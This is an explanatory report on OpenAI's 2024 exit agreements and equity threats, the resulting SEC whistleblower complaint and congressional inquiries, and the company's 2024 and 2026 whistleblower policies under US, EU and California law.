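# OpenAI's response to the 2024 SEC whistleblower complaint and its revised employee policies

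## The exit agreements and their withdrawal in May 2024

In July 2024 news broke that anonymous whistleblowers had asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the contracts OpenAI had its employees sign. The whistleblowers alleged that the contracts illegally kept staff from warning regulators about the risks of the company's technology, according to eDiscovery Today (2024), which summarised a Washington Post report. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protects employees' right to make protected disclosures (reports of wrongdoing, usually to a public authority, for which the law forbids retaliation), and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. It removed those terms in May 2024, after a few days of very bad press.

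OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an exit agreement that included confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, a release of claims (a promise not to sue over the job) and some further duties. Many technology companies ask staff to sign a confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, which is a promise not to reveal the company's non-public information. A non-disparagement term is a promise not to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public.

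### What departing employees signed

The exit agreement had force because OpenAI's employees often receive most of their expected pay as equity. Vox put the company's value at about $80 billion in May 2024. People in the industry think of vested equity, which an employee has already earned, much as they think of salary already in the bank. But OpenAI was a private company, so employees could not sell their shares on a stock exchange. To turn them into cash, they had to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges. CNBC (2024) counted three tender offers between mid-2021 and March 2024.

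Departing employees received a separation letter that required anyone with vested equity to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep that equity. The release contained the non-disparagement term, which lasted for life. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after only seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, an OpenAI representative insisted on the original deadline. Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told, "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity." A contract usually requires each side to give something, known as consideration, and here OpenAI's consideration was vested equity that the employees already had. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to claw back vested equity is "egregious and unusual."

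One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent new papers with a different threat. If he did not sign, he could not take part in future tender offers, so he would keep the equity but might never be able to sell it. Vox pointed out that this version let the company say truthfully that it had never taken anyone's equity back.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post co-written by Adam Scholl on the online forum LessWrong, quotes the clauses. Signatories promised to make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way calculated to harm its reputation. They also accepted liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach, with no upper limit. According to the post, one critical blog article could in principle cost its writer more than they owned.

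It is unclear how much of this a court would have enforced, but few people would risk several million dollars to find out. One signatory, commenting under the post, had assumed that the term could not cover true and reasonable criticism, and later got legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had also signed, thought the post read a neighbouring clause on "interference" far too broadly.

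Outsiders knew nothing of this because the agreement itself was secret. Signatories had to keep its terms confidential "now and forever", and according to *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024), even acknowledging that the NDA existed was a breach. Former employees therefore could not explain their silence about OpenAI, and current employees had little chance of learning what terms they would face when they left. According to the LessWrong post, the non-disparagement term went back to at least 2017. The threat to equity seems to be newer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, dated it to 2019, and a former employee from 2017 recalled having no equity to lose because OpenAI was still a non-profit then.

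The secrecy ended with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, recounts that he announced his resignation on LessWrong in April 2024 without mentioning the exit agreement. On 11 May he confirmed in a comment that he had refused to sign it and had given up equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. He wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise the company, but was "not sure what I'd want to say yet."

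AIWI quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's claim that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. That seems slightly too strong, since *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists several other former staff who say they never signed, some perhaps because OpenAI never asked them to. But Kokotajlo's refusal, and his willingness to talk about it, made the agreement public.

### Vox's reports and Altman's apology

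Kelsey Piper published the first Vox report on 17 May 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When asked whether it was, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." Kokotajlo believed that he had surrendered his equity, and OpenAI maintained that it had cancelled nobody's. Both can be true if the company threatened to cancel equity but never did so, though the threat alone was enough to keep people quiet.

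The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on X. He acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Kwon wrote to staff that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier, and took the blame for how long it had lasted.

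Piper's second report, on 22 May, compared these apologies with company documents. Kwon had signed a separation letter that stated the 60-day condition in plain language, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the NDA. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, and all three signatures on the signature page were his. Those documents also contained the 60-day clause. They gave the company "sole and absolute discretion" to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero, and discretion over who could sell in a tender offer.

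Altman's signature does not prove that he knew what the documents said. Chief executives sign long legal documents without reading them closely, and he may have done so here. But these documents governed how OpenAI's people got paid, and the company did not respond when Vox asked whether they contradicted his statement. Kwon's position was more awkward, because the letter he signed contained little legalese and was quite clear about what would happen.

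Some former staff never accepted Altman's account. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in an April 2025 court declaration supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov accused Altman of having lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices and how involved he was in them. By then, Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor. His judgment drew on his time at OpenAI, but he added no documents to those Vox had already published.

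### The memo of 23 May

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on Wednesday 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day, OpenAI sent former employees a memo acknowledging that the recipient "may have been informed" that they had to sign a release with a non-disparagement term to keep vested equity, according to a CNBC account excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) quoted OpenAI as saying that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units," whether or not the person had signed. The company also announced that it would remove the non-disparagement term from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from their existing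 non-disparagement promises, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual."

In a mutual non-disparagement agreement, the company and the former employee each promise not to criticise the other. One sensible reason to treat these agreements separately is that a former employee may want to hold OpenAI to its promise. But the people who can negotiate them tend to be senior employees, who tend to know the most. Piper, commenting on the LessWrong post, put Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, in this group, and thought the Anthropic leaders who had come from OpenAI were probably in it too. Bloomberg accordingly wrote that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees.

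In its release emails, OpenAI told some recipients that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which presumably covered the secrecy clause as well, but it released others only from the non-disparagement term and a promise not to solicit. One person in the second group noticed that they could now criticise OpenAI but still could not admit that the agreement existed, and asked the human resources department for permission to mention it, which OpenAI gave. Another pointed out that the original contract allowed changes only in a document signed by both sides, so the legal status of an email from one side was unclear.

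OpenAI also left in place the confidentiality agreements that employees had signed on joining. Kokotajlo, who had signed nothing on leaving, was still bound by his. For safety concerns, these agreements may well matter more than the non-disparagement terms. One former employee explained in the same thread that a confidentiality agreement already covers whatever a person saw inside the company, so a non-disparagement term matters only for criticism based on public information. After May 2024, most former employees could say that OpenAI was behaving recklessly, but not necessarily what they had seen that made them think so.

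Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people the memo released. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated, from an incomplete list of former staff, that over 500 people may have signed exit agreements, and found five who had publicly confirmed their release. It suggested that OpenAI had not written to everyone, and raised particular concern about former employees who now evaluated or regulated AI companies for governments. Piper disagreed, because about half a dozen sources from before the memo had all since confirmed their release, as had many other former employees. Apart from people with mutual agreements, Piper knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received an email. People who had signed earlier did not reliably get the email but could get a release by asking for one.

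Piper's evidence is better here than a count of public statements because it is closer to the people concerned, most of whom have no reason to make a public statement. The reply was that people in policy and evaluation jobs could easily have settled the matter with a sentence, so their silence remained odd.

### What former employees still wanted

Piper called OpenAI's fuller statement "a huge step forward" over Altman's first apology, but noted that the company had not promised to stop excluding people from tender offers. A company that controls the sale of its shares has leverage over anyone who has not yet sold. OpenAI conceded much of this in June. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) described a new document under which current and former staff would have the same sales limit. In at least two earlier tender offers, the limit had been $10 million for current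 employees and $2 million for former ones. OpenAI would also no longer exclude people who had gone to competitors, and would not enforce a provision that let it buy back anyone's equity at "fair market value" at any time. Current employees kept priority when sellers offered more shares than investors wanted.

By then some former employees were asking for more than the repair of their own contracts. On 4 June thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI staff and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Kokotajlo and Hilton signed by name, while the four current OpenAI employees stayed anonymous. The letter asked every advanced AI company to accept four principles:

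1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that they protect trade secrets.
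4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI's memo had already met most of the demand to end the ban on criticism. The last demand was harder to meet because it would have loosened the confidentiality agreements, which the memo left unchanged. The signatories limited this demand by accepting that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed.

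According to AIWI, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and would keep talking to governments and civil society. Held also pointed to the Integrity Line, an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports, and to a new Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI did not accept the four principles in this reply. The Integrity Line partly meets the signatories' request for an anonymous channel, but they had wanted one that also reached regulators and an outside body. Daniel Ziegler, a signatory who had left OpenAI in 2021, told CNN that outsiders could hardly tell how seriously the company took its safety commitments.

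The letter's premise was that ordinary whistleblower law protects reports of illegal conduct, while many AI risks don't involve breaking the law. The whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn thought this was too pessimistic. In Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024), he noted that about 45 states, including California, have public policy exceptions that should protect an employee who warns the authorities of a possible catastrophe.

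*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) raised a different objection, which applies even if OpenAI kept every promise it made in May. OpenAI gave up its non-disparagement terms voluntarily and the law did not change, so it or any other AI company could propose similar terms again. Courts might well refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but the prospect of a lawsuit can still keep people quiet. Anthropic had also used such terms. AIWI reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed in July 2024 that the company had been removing them from its standard severance agreements since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

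Bullock and Arnold's remedy was the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees who report serious dangers from AI even if the company has broken no law, and no contract could waive that protection. It covers reports to the government or inside the company, but not disclosures to the press. A former employee who, like Kokotajlo, wanted the freedom to criticise OpenAI publicly would still depend on the contract terms the company chose.

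## The SEC complaint and OpenAI's answers to the press and Congress

OpenAI's changes in May 2024 dealt mainly with what former employees could say in public. The SEC complaint concerned a narrower freedom, to tell the regulator about possible violations of securities law. The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, had found the June open letter too pessimistic about existing whistleblower law. He explained in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that his firm first filed a formal complaint and then, on 1 July, wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to press for an immediate investigation. The complaint is confidential, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from the letter, which became public on Saturday 13 July, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024).

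### Rule 21F-17(a) and private companies

The whistleblowers based their complaint on the SEC's Rule 21F-17(a). The rule, in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to "take any action to impede an individual" from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement against such contact. Some information covered by lawyer-client confidentiality is exempt.

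The SEC adopted the rule in 2011 to support a reward programme that Congress had created the year before. A whistleblower whose information leads to a successful SEC case can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep*.

All of this covers only securities law, so the rule doesn't help an employee who thinks a model is dangerous unless the danger is connected to securities, for example because the company misled its investors about it. That can happen at a private company too, since the law against securities fraud also covers shares that don't trade on an exchange.

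The rule's wording, "no person", is broad enough to include private companies, and in September 2023 the SEC applied it to Monolith Resources, a privately held clean technology company in Nebraska with 236 employees. According to NYU's *SEC Takes First Rule 21F-17(a) Action Against Private Company*, Monolith was the first private company charged under the rule that was neither a broker nor an investment adviser. It paid $225,000.

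But Monolith settled, so no court had to decide whether the SEC's authority extended as far as the agency claimed. A commentator in The National Law Review has questioned whether the SEC's jurisdiction extends to "any person". In *Think Because You Are a Private Company* (2023), the law firm Wiley advised private companies to check their separation agreements. OpenAI had raised billions from investors and paid its staff largely in equity, so it would have had a harder time than Monolith arguing that securities law did not apply to it. OpenAI did not make that argument in any of its public answers in July and August 2024.

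### The four alleged clauses

The whistleblowers objected to contracts that people signed to get a job at OpenAI as well as those they signed to get severance pay. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto (2024), Kohn's firm, listed four kinds of clause:

1. Non-disparagement terms with no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
2. A duty to get OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
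3. A duty to keep the agreements secret, although the agreements themselves violated securities law.
4. A waiver of the compensation that Congress had intended for whistleblowers.

The secrecy allegation makes sense because a contract that breaks Rule 21F-17(a) is itself evidence of a securities violation, and an employee who may not reveal its terms can't report that violation. Kohn's firm cited a January 2024 SEC order against J.P. Morgan Securities, which had made clients keep even the existence of their settlement agreements confidential. J.P. Morgan paid $18 million. OpenAI's exit agreement had a very similar secrecy clause.

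The waiver matters because reporting an employer can end a career, and the whistleblower award is meant to compensate for that risk. Monolith's agreement expressly allowed former employees to file charges with any government agency but barred them from collecting money an agency awarded. The SEC still found a violation, although it had no evidence that Monolith had enforced the clause against any of the 22 people who signed it.

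The strength of the allegations depends on contract wording that outsiders mostly can't check. If another sentence in the same contract permitted reports to government agencies, the allegations about non-disparagement and consent would be much weaker. After Monolith, that sentence would not weaken the allegation about a waiver of awards.

### Why correcting the contracts might not be enough

The whistleblowers knew OpenAI was already changing its contracts. They asked the SEC to investigate the company's "prior NDAs" and review the corrections. Their lawyers wanted enforcement even if the corrections were genuine. Their main precedent was the SEC's first case of this kind, against the Houston engineering company KBR. Kohn's firm says it brought that case too.

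KBR had witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they would not discuss the interview without permission from its legal department and could lose their jobs if they did. In its 2015 order, *In the Matter of KBR, Inc*, the SEC acknowledged that it did not know of anyone the statement had kept from contacting it, or of any case in which KBR had enforced it. KBR had used the form since before the rule existed, and had added a paragraph telling employees that they could report to any government agency without asking the legal department or telling the company afterwards. The SEC still found a violation because the old wording was enough to discourage people. KBR paid $130,000 and agreed to contact US employees who had signed the statement since August 2011.

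If the SEC read OpenAI's contracts in the same way, it would not matter much that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity or that it had dropped the non-disparagement terms before the letter was sent, though both facts would still affect the penalty. When the SEC set Monolith's fine, it considered the company's corrections, including a notice to former employees that their agreements did not limit their right to awards.

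KBR is a weaker precedent than Kohn's letter suggests. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings, and a footnote in the order states that they bind nobody else. The case is good evidence of how the SEC interpreted its rule in 2015, but much weaker evidence of what a judge would decide if OpenAI contested a case in court.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* lists four remedies that the whistleblowers requested. They asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement, and notify all past and current employees of its violations and of their right to report to the SEC. They also wanted OpenAI to pay a fine for the improper agreements and correct the culture of secrecy that the agreements had created. According to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune,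 *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, they wanted a separate fine for each agreement.

The notice probably matters more than the fine. Monolith's penalty came to about $10,000 per agreement. The SEC does not calculate penalties that way, but at the same rate 500 exit agreements would cost OpenAI about $5 million, which is very little for a company of its size. A notice would reach people who signed years ago and may still believe they need permission to talk to the government. Legal Dive likewise said that even if OpenAI's newest agreements were lawful, people who had signed the old ones would still need to be told their rights, and some might be owed money, such as withheld severance pay.

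### What OpenAI said in July and August 2024

OpenAI first responded when the Washington Post reported on the letter in mid-July. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, said that the company's whistleblower policy protected "protected disclosures" and that OpenAI had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. OpenAI had not yet published the policy, so readers could not check her description of it.

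On 22 July, Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King sent Altman a letter with twelve questions, most of them about safety testing and security (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked whether OpenAI would confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers, and asked whether it did so itself. Soon afterwards OpenAI posted several statements on X, including one about revising the employment contracts, which The Decoder thought might be a response to the senators.

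Jason Kwon replied to the senators on 31 July. NDTV reported that he promised OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements against current or former employees, except in specific cases of a mutual agreement. He said the employee handbook "makes clear" that employees may report to any national, federal, state or local government agency, and that it prohibits retaliation against those who raise concerns. He also said that the Integrity Line, the anonymous internal channel, dated from March 2024, and that OpenAI had written to current and former employees again in July and updated its documents.

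The next day, Altman posted on X that OpenAI wanted current and former employees to "feel comfortable" raising concerns. He wrote that in May the company had voided its non-disparagement terms and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity, which he said it had never done.

The last of these answers came from another spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, responding to a letter Senator Chuck Grassley sent on 1 August. According to a Washington Post story in the Portland Press Herald, she said the whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to raise issues with any government agency. She added, "We voided non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees back in May".

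The word "all" is wrong if Kwon's letter is right, because Kwon had told the senators a day earlier that OpenAI might still enforce mutual agreements. The memo of 23 May contained the same exception. A senator who read only Bourgeois's statement would have thought that nobody was still bound, though she may just have been shortening a complicated position for a newspaper. "Voided" is also a stronger word than Kwon's promise not to enforce. A void term has no legal effect, but a company that promises not to enforce a term could later try to break the promise.

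### The answers compared with the four clauses

OpenAI's statements are strongest on the non-disparagement terms. All four speakers said the company had dropped these terms or would not enforce them, and someone without such a term doesn't need an exception to it. The statements still leave a gap for people with mutual non-disparagement agreements. Their contracts may allow reports to the SEC, but OpenAI did not say so in any of its statements.

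OpenAI's statements only partly addressed whether employees needed the company's consent before reporting. Wong used the general phrase "protected disclosures" without specifying which disclosures OpenAI considered protected. Kwon and Bourgeois were more specific, and their assurances were broader than the SEC rule because they covered every government agency and were not limited to securities violations. But neither said that an employee could report without asking the company first. KBR did say this in its corrected wording, which it put into the confidentiality statement that people signed, whereas OpenAI's assurances referred to a policy and a handbook.

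In a letter of 8 August published by Warren's office (U.S. Senate, 2024), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked OpenAI which document governs if its handbook and employment agreements conflict. If the contract prevails, an employee who relies on the handbook could be in breach. Former employees are in a worse position, because a handbook is written for current employees and the contract may be the only document they can rely on.

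In their statements, Wong, Kwon, Altman and Bourgeois did not mention the clause that required the agreements to be kept secret. By then the clause had lost much of its practical force, since Vox had published parts of the exit papers and OpenAI had given at least one former employee permission to acknowledge theirs. But someone who had kept quiet about their contract since 2020 would not have learned from these statements whether they could now show it to the SEC. They could infer permission from the assurance about government agencies, though most people would want to ask a lawyer first.

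None of them mentioned the waiver of whistleblower awards either. The assurance about government agencies does not help here, because the SEC fined Monolith even though its contract contained a similar one. OpenAI neither denied that its old agreements had included such a waiver nor said that it had cancelled it.

In fairness to OpenAI, spokespeople answer reporters in a sentence or two, and none of the five senators' questions was about consent, secrecy or awards. The documents OpenAI updated in July may have fixed all four problems, and OpenAI could easily have shown this by publishing them.

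Kwon had less excuse on tender offers, because the senators had directly asked OpenAI to commit to removing any other provision that it could use to penalise critics, "such as the ability to prevent employees from selling their equity". Kwon replied only with the assurance about vested equity that OpenAI had been giving since May, which didn't answer their question. The omission is strange, since OpenAI had told its staff in June that former employees would get the same sales limits as current ones. Kwon could have repeated that to the senators and largely satisfied them. Leaving it out gave former employees some reason to wonder how firm the June promise was.

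### Congress asks for the documents

Grassley's office had obtained the whistleblowers' letter and supplied it to Reuters. His staff spoke with OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and requested records. Grassley (2024) then put three questions to Altman in his letter of 1 August, with a deadline of 15 August:

1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
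2. How many requests had employees made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had OpenAI permitted each disclosure?
3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced since 2023, and how had each one ended?

The question about requests was well chosen. If employees had asked for permission to talk to the government, the consent clause was working as the whistleblowers alleged, and any refusal would have been very damaging. An answer of zero would have been harder to interpret, because employees might not have wanted to report anything or might have been afraid to ask.

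Clare Slattery, a spokesperson for Grassley, told the Washington Post at the beginning of August that OpenAI had not yet provided the documents his staff had requested. The deadline in the letter was still two weeks away, so this shows only that OpenAI was slow.

Warren and Trahan gave OpenAI until 22 August to respond. They requested every version of the handbook since January 2022, the messages OpenAI had sent to employees in May and July, and the updated documents. They also asked how many reports the Integrity Line had received, how many of those had reached the board, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who made one. When they summarised Kwon's letter, they wrote that OpenAI had voided non-disparagement provisions for "all current and former employees", but they left out the exception for mutual agreements.

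Any replies would have gone to the lawmakers' offices, which don't have to publish them. A letter from members of Congress is also only a request, so without a subpoena OpenAI could answer as much or as little as it liked.

### The status of the complaint

The SEC does not appear to have publicly charged OpenAI over these agreements by December 2026. That is weak evidence about what it did with the complaint, because the SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential and can close one without announcing that it existed.

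The agency kept enforcing the rule for a time, charging seven public companies under Rule 21F-17(a) in September 2024, two months after the letter became public. Gensler left in January 2025, and that month President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Kohn's firm had cited as a reason for the SEC to act. The rule was still in force in June 2026.

OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public could lead it to disclose more. Wehner (2026) reported on 8 June 2026, in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, that the company had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration statement that US companies file before first selling shares to the public, and had not decided on timing. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave its valuation as $852 billion. SEC staff can review a confidential filing, but the public cannot see it.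 OpenAI does not seem to have released a public version by early December 2026, so it is unknown whether the draft mentions an inquiry into the employee agreements.

A public version would have to describe any material legal proceedings, meaning those important enough to matter to investors, including any that OpenAI knows a government authority is planning. Leaving out the complaint would not prove that the SEC had dropped it, because penalties under this rule have been so small that OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably decide that investors don't need to know.

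## The published whistleblower policy, 2024 and 2026

OpenAI did not publish the whistleblower policy that Hannah Wong cited in July 2024 until that October. The earliest published text is the three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024). According to AIWI, OpenAI said when it published the text that it "has long had" the policy. That is probably true, but OpenAI had updated some of its employee documents in July, so the October text may differ from the one Wong described.

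OpenAI (2026) says it opened the Integrity Line in April 2024, while Kwon had told the senators it was March. Both dates are before the exit agreements became news, so the line was not a reaction to the bad press.

On 12 January 2026 OpenAI replaced the policy with a much longer one, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). It has thirteen pages, and the last four are an appendix of rules for particular countries.

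### What changed between the versions

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns covered | Violations of law or OpenAI policy, including policies on AI safety | Misconduct, plus a separate category of "AI Safety Concerns" that need not involve any violation |
| Where to report | A manager, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line | The same, plus Compliance, security investigators and, in some countries, a grievance committee |
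| Who handles misconduct | Unnamed "dedicated functions" | Typically Compliance, Employee Relations or one of the security teams |
| Outside authorities | No ban on reporting to agencies that enforce the law | Freedom to report to such agencies and to Congress, without telling OpenAI first |
| Anonymity | Anonymous reports through the Integrity Line | The same, with anonymous two-way messages |
| Good faith | No definition | A reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern needs more attention |
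| Deadlines | None | For misconduct: acknowledgement within 2 business days, an update within 30 days, and in some cases a check 30 to 45 days after closure |

The new sentence most relevant to the SEC complaint is "You do not need to notify OpenAI in advance." It rules out the alleged consent requirement more clearly than OpenAI's 2024 answers did, but it appears in a policy, while the alleged clause was in contracts. Warren and Trahan had asked which document governs if the two conflict, and the policy does not settle this.

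The best evidence about the contracts comes from OpenAI's survey answers in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute graded nine AI companies. OpenAI said that its confidentiality clauses have exceptions for reports inside the company and to regulators, and repeated that it has non-disparagement clauses only in mutual agreements. Neither version of the policy mentions whistleblower awards, which another of the alleged clauses concerned.

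Under the new definition, a report based on a sincere but unreasonable belief is not made in good faith. It is not made in bad faith either, because OpenAI treats a report as bad faith only if the employee knows it to be false or misleading. This probably matters little, because the standard of believing that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed" is easy to meet.

One written protection became weaker. In 2024 OpenAI forbade its personnel to try to find out who had made an anonymous report. The 2026 policy has no such ban, and OpenAI instead assures staff that it cannot access the metadata that would identify them. That helps against a technical search, but a manager can often guess who wrote a report from its contents, especially if few people attended the meeting it describes.

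The policy's general definition of who it covers also omits former employees, though it includes contractors and interns. Former employees appear only in the EU section of the appendix. In the survey, OpenAI also left them off its list of people protected from retaliation. The omission is strange because the company's troubles began with how it treated people who had left.

### A launch in breach of the Preparedness Framework

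Suppose an employee believes OpenAI is about to launch a model in breach of its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks. For example, the model might be capable enough in biology to need extra safeguards that are not ready.

Under the 2024 policy, an employee could report a concern to a manager, HR, Legal or the Integrity Line. How OpenAI handled the report depended on how someone there classified it. The policy's examples of concerns included violations of company policies on the safe development of AI, but its description of misconduct investigations covered only violations of law, regulation or the Employee Handbook. It classed "research and product roadmap or launches" as business or policy decisions, and complaints about those went to the team responsible for the subject. For a complaint about a model launch, that could well be the team launching the model.

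If OpenAI treated the report as misconduct, it would investigate and might escalate the case to the board's Audit Committee. The policy did not identify who would make the final decision on either route. Employees who gave their names might get feedback "on a case-by-case basis", but OpenAI promised none to anonymous reporters.

This report clearly falls under the 2026 policy, which lists "Noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as its first example of an AI Safety Concern. OpenAI suggests that normal business discussions are often the best place to raise such concerns, but the employee can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then reviews the concern with subject-matter experts. They may conclude that the launch is a business or policy decision that already has "appropriate stakeholder involvement". Or they may escalate the concern to senior leadership, the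 Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on severe risks) or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

The review is narrower than the employee would probably want. Its stated goal is to determine whether the right decision makers are acting on sufficient information. Compliance does not have to establish whether the launch breaches the framework, and OpenAI says the process is "not considered a formal investigation". A well-informed executive who decided to launch anyway could pass this test. OpenAI's leadership could also override an objection from the Safety Advisory Group, a power the Future of Life Institute recommended removing.

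There is a reasonable case for this design. Many safety disagreements are about judgement, such as whether a safeguard is good enough, and treating each one as an accusation would make people more reluctant to speak up. But whether OpenAI has followed a written framework is closer to a question of fact than most of the policy's other examples, so OpenAI could have sent those concerns to an investigator.

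OpenAI's policy counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, so an employee's treatment depends on whether colleagues broke the rules on purpose, which is hard to know for someone who wasn't involved in the decision. An investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether a violation occurred, then agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and, barring special circumstances, gives an update within 30 days. It "may" also check again later, in cases such as retaliation or harassment.

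OpenAI promises to tell the employee when the safety review has ended. It sets no deadline for this and does not promise to delay a launch in the meantime, so the model could be public before the employee hears anything.

### Reports to authorities and to the press

OpenAI strongly encourages staff to use its internal channels, but using only those channels for concerns about securities carries a legal risk. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites the US Supreme Court's *Digital Realty* ruling, which held that the anti-retaliation provisions of the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the SEC's reward programme, protect only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who gave the Integrity Line evidence that OpenAI had misled investors, and lost their job the next week before reporting to the SEC, could not rely on those provisions.

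California's general whistleblower statute also protects employees who report a violation of law to a superior, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that in more than nine out of ten retaliation cases brought against companies under federal whistleblower law, the employee had reported internally. This doesn't show that internal reports are riskier than external ones, because if most people tell their employer first, they will make up most of the cases even if the risks are equal.

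OpenAI still forbids employees from giving confidential information to the press. Its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", and removing documents from its IT system unless the law protects doing so. In its January announcement, OpenAI wrote that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. It cited the technology's implications for US national security. An employee may therefore be free to give the California Attorney General a document that they could be fired for giving to a newspaper.

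The EU appendix describes narrow exceptions based on EU law. Public disclosure may have protection there if the employee:

- has already reported to the company or an authority, and neither took appropriate action in time;
- reasonably believes that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest; or
- reasonably believes that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence.

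The first exception is close to what the signatories of the June 2024 letter asked every advanced AI company to accept. OpenAI's policy has no equivalent exception for its staff in California.

OpenAI described its policy more generously in the Future of Life Institute survey. Asked whether the policy protects disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels fail, it chose "Full", the strongest answer available. In its added note, OpenAI quoted only the passage on government agencies, which does not support its claim to protect disclosures to journalists. The institute gave OpenAI 5 out of 10 for protecting public disclosure.

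### What California law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, became law in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. In late January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both conditions, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

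The whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, protects "covered employees" who report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. No policy or contract may prevent such a report.

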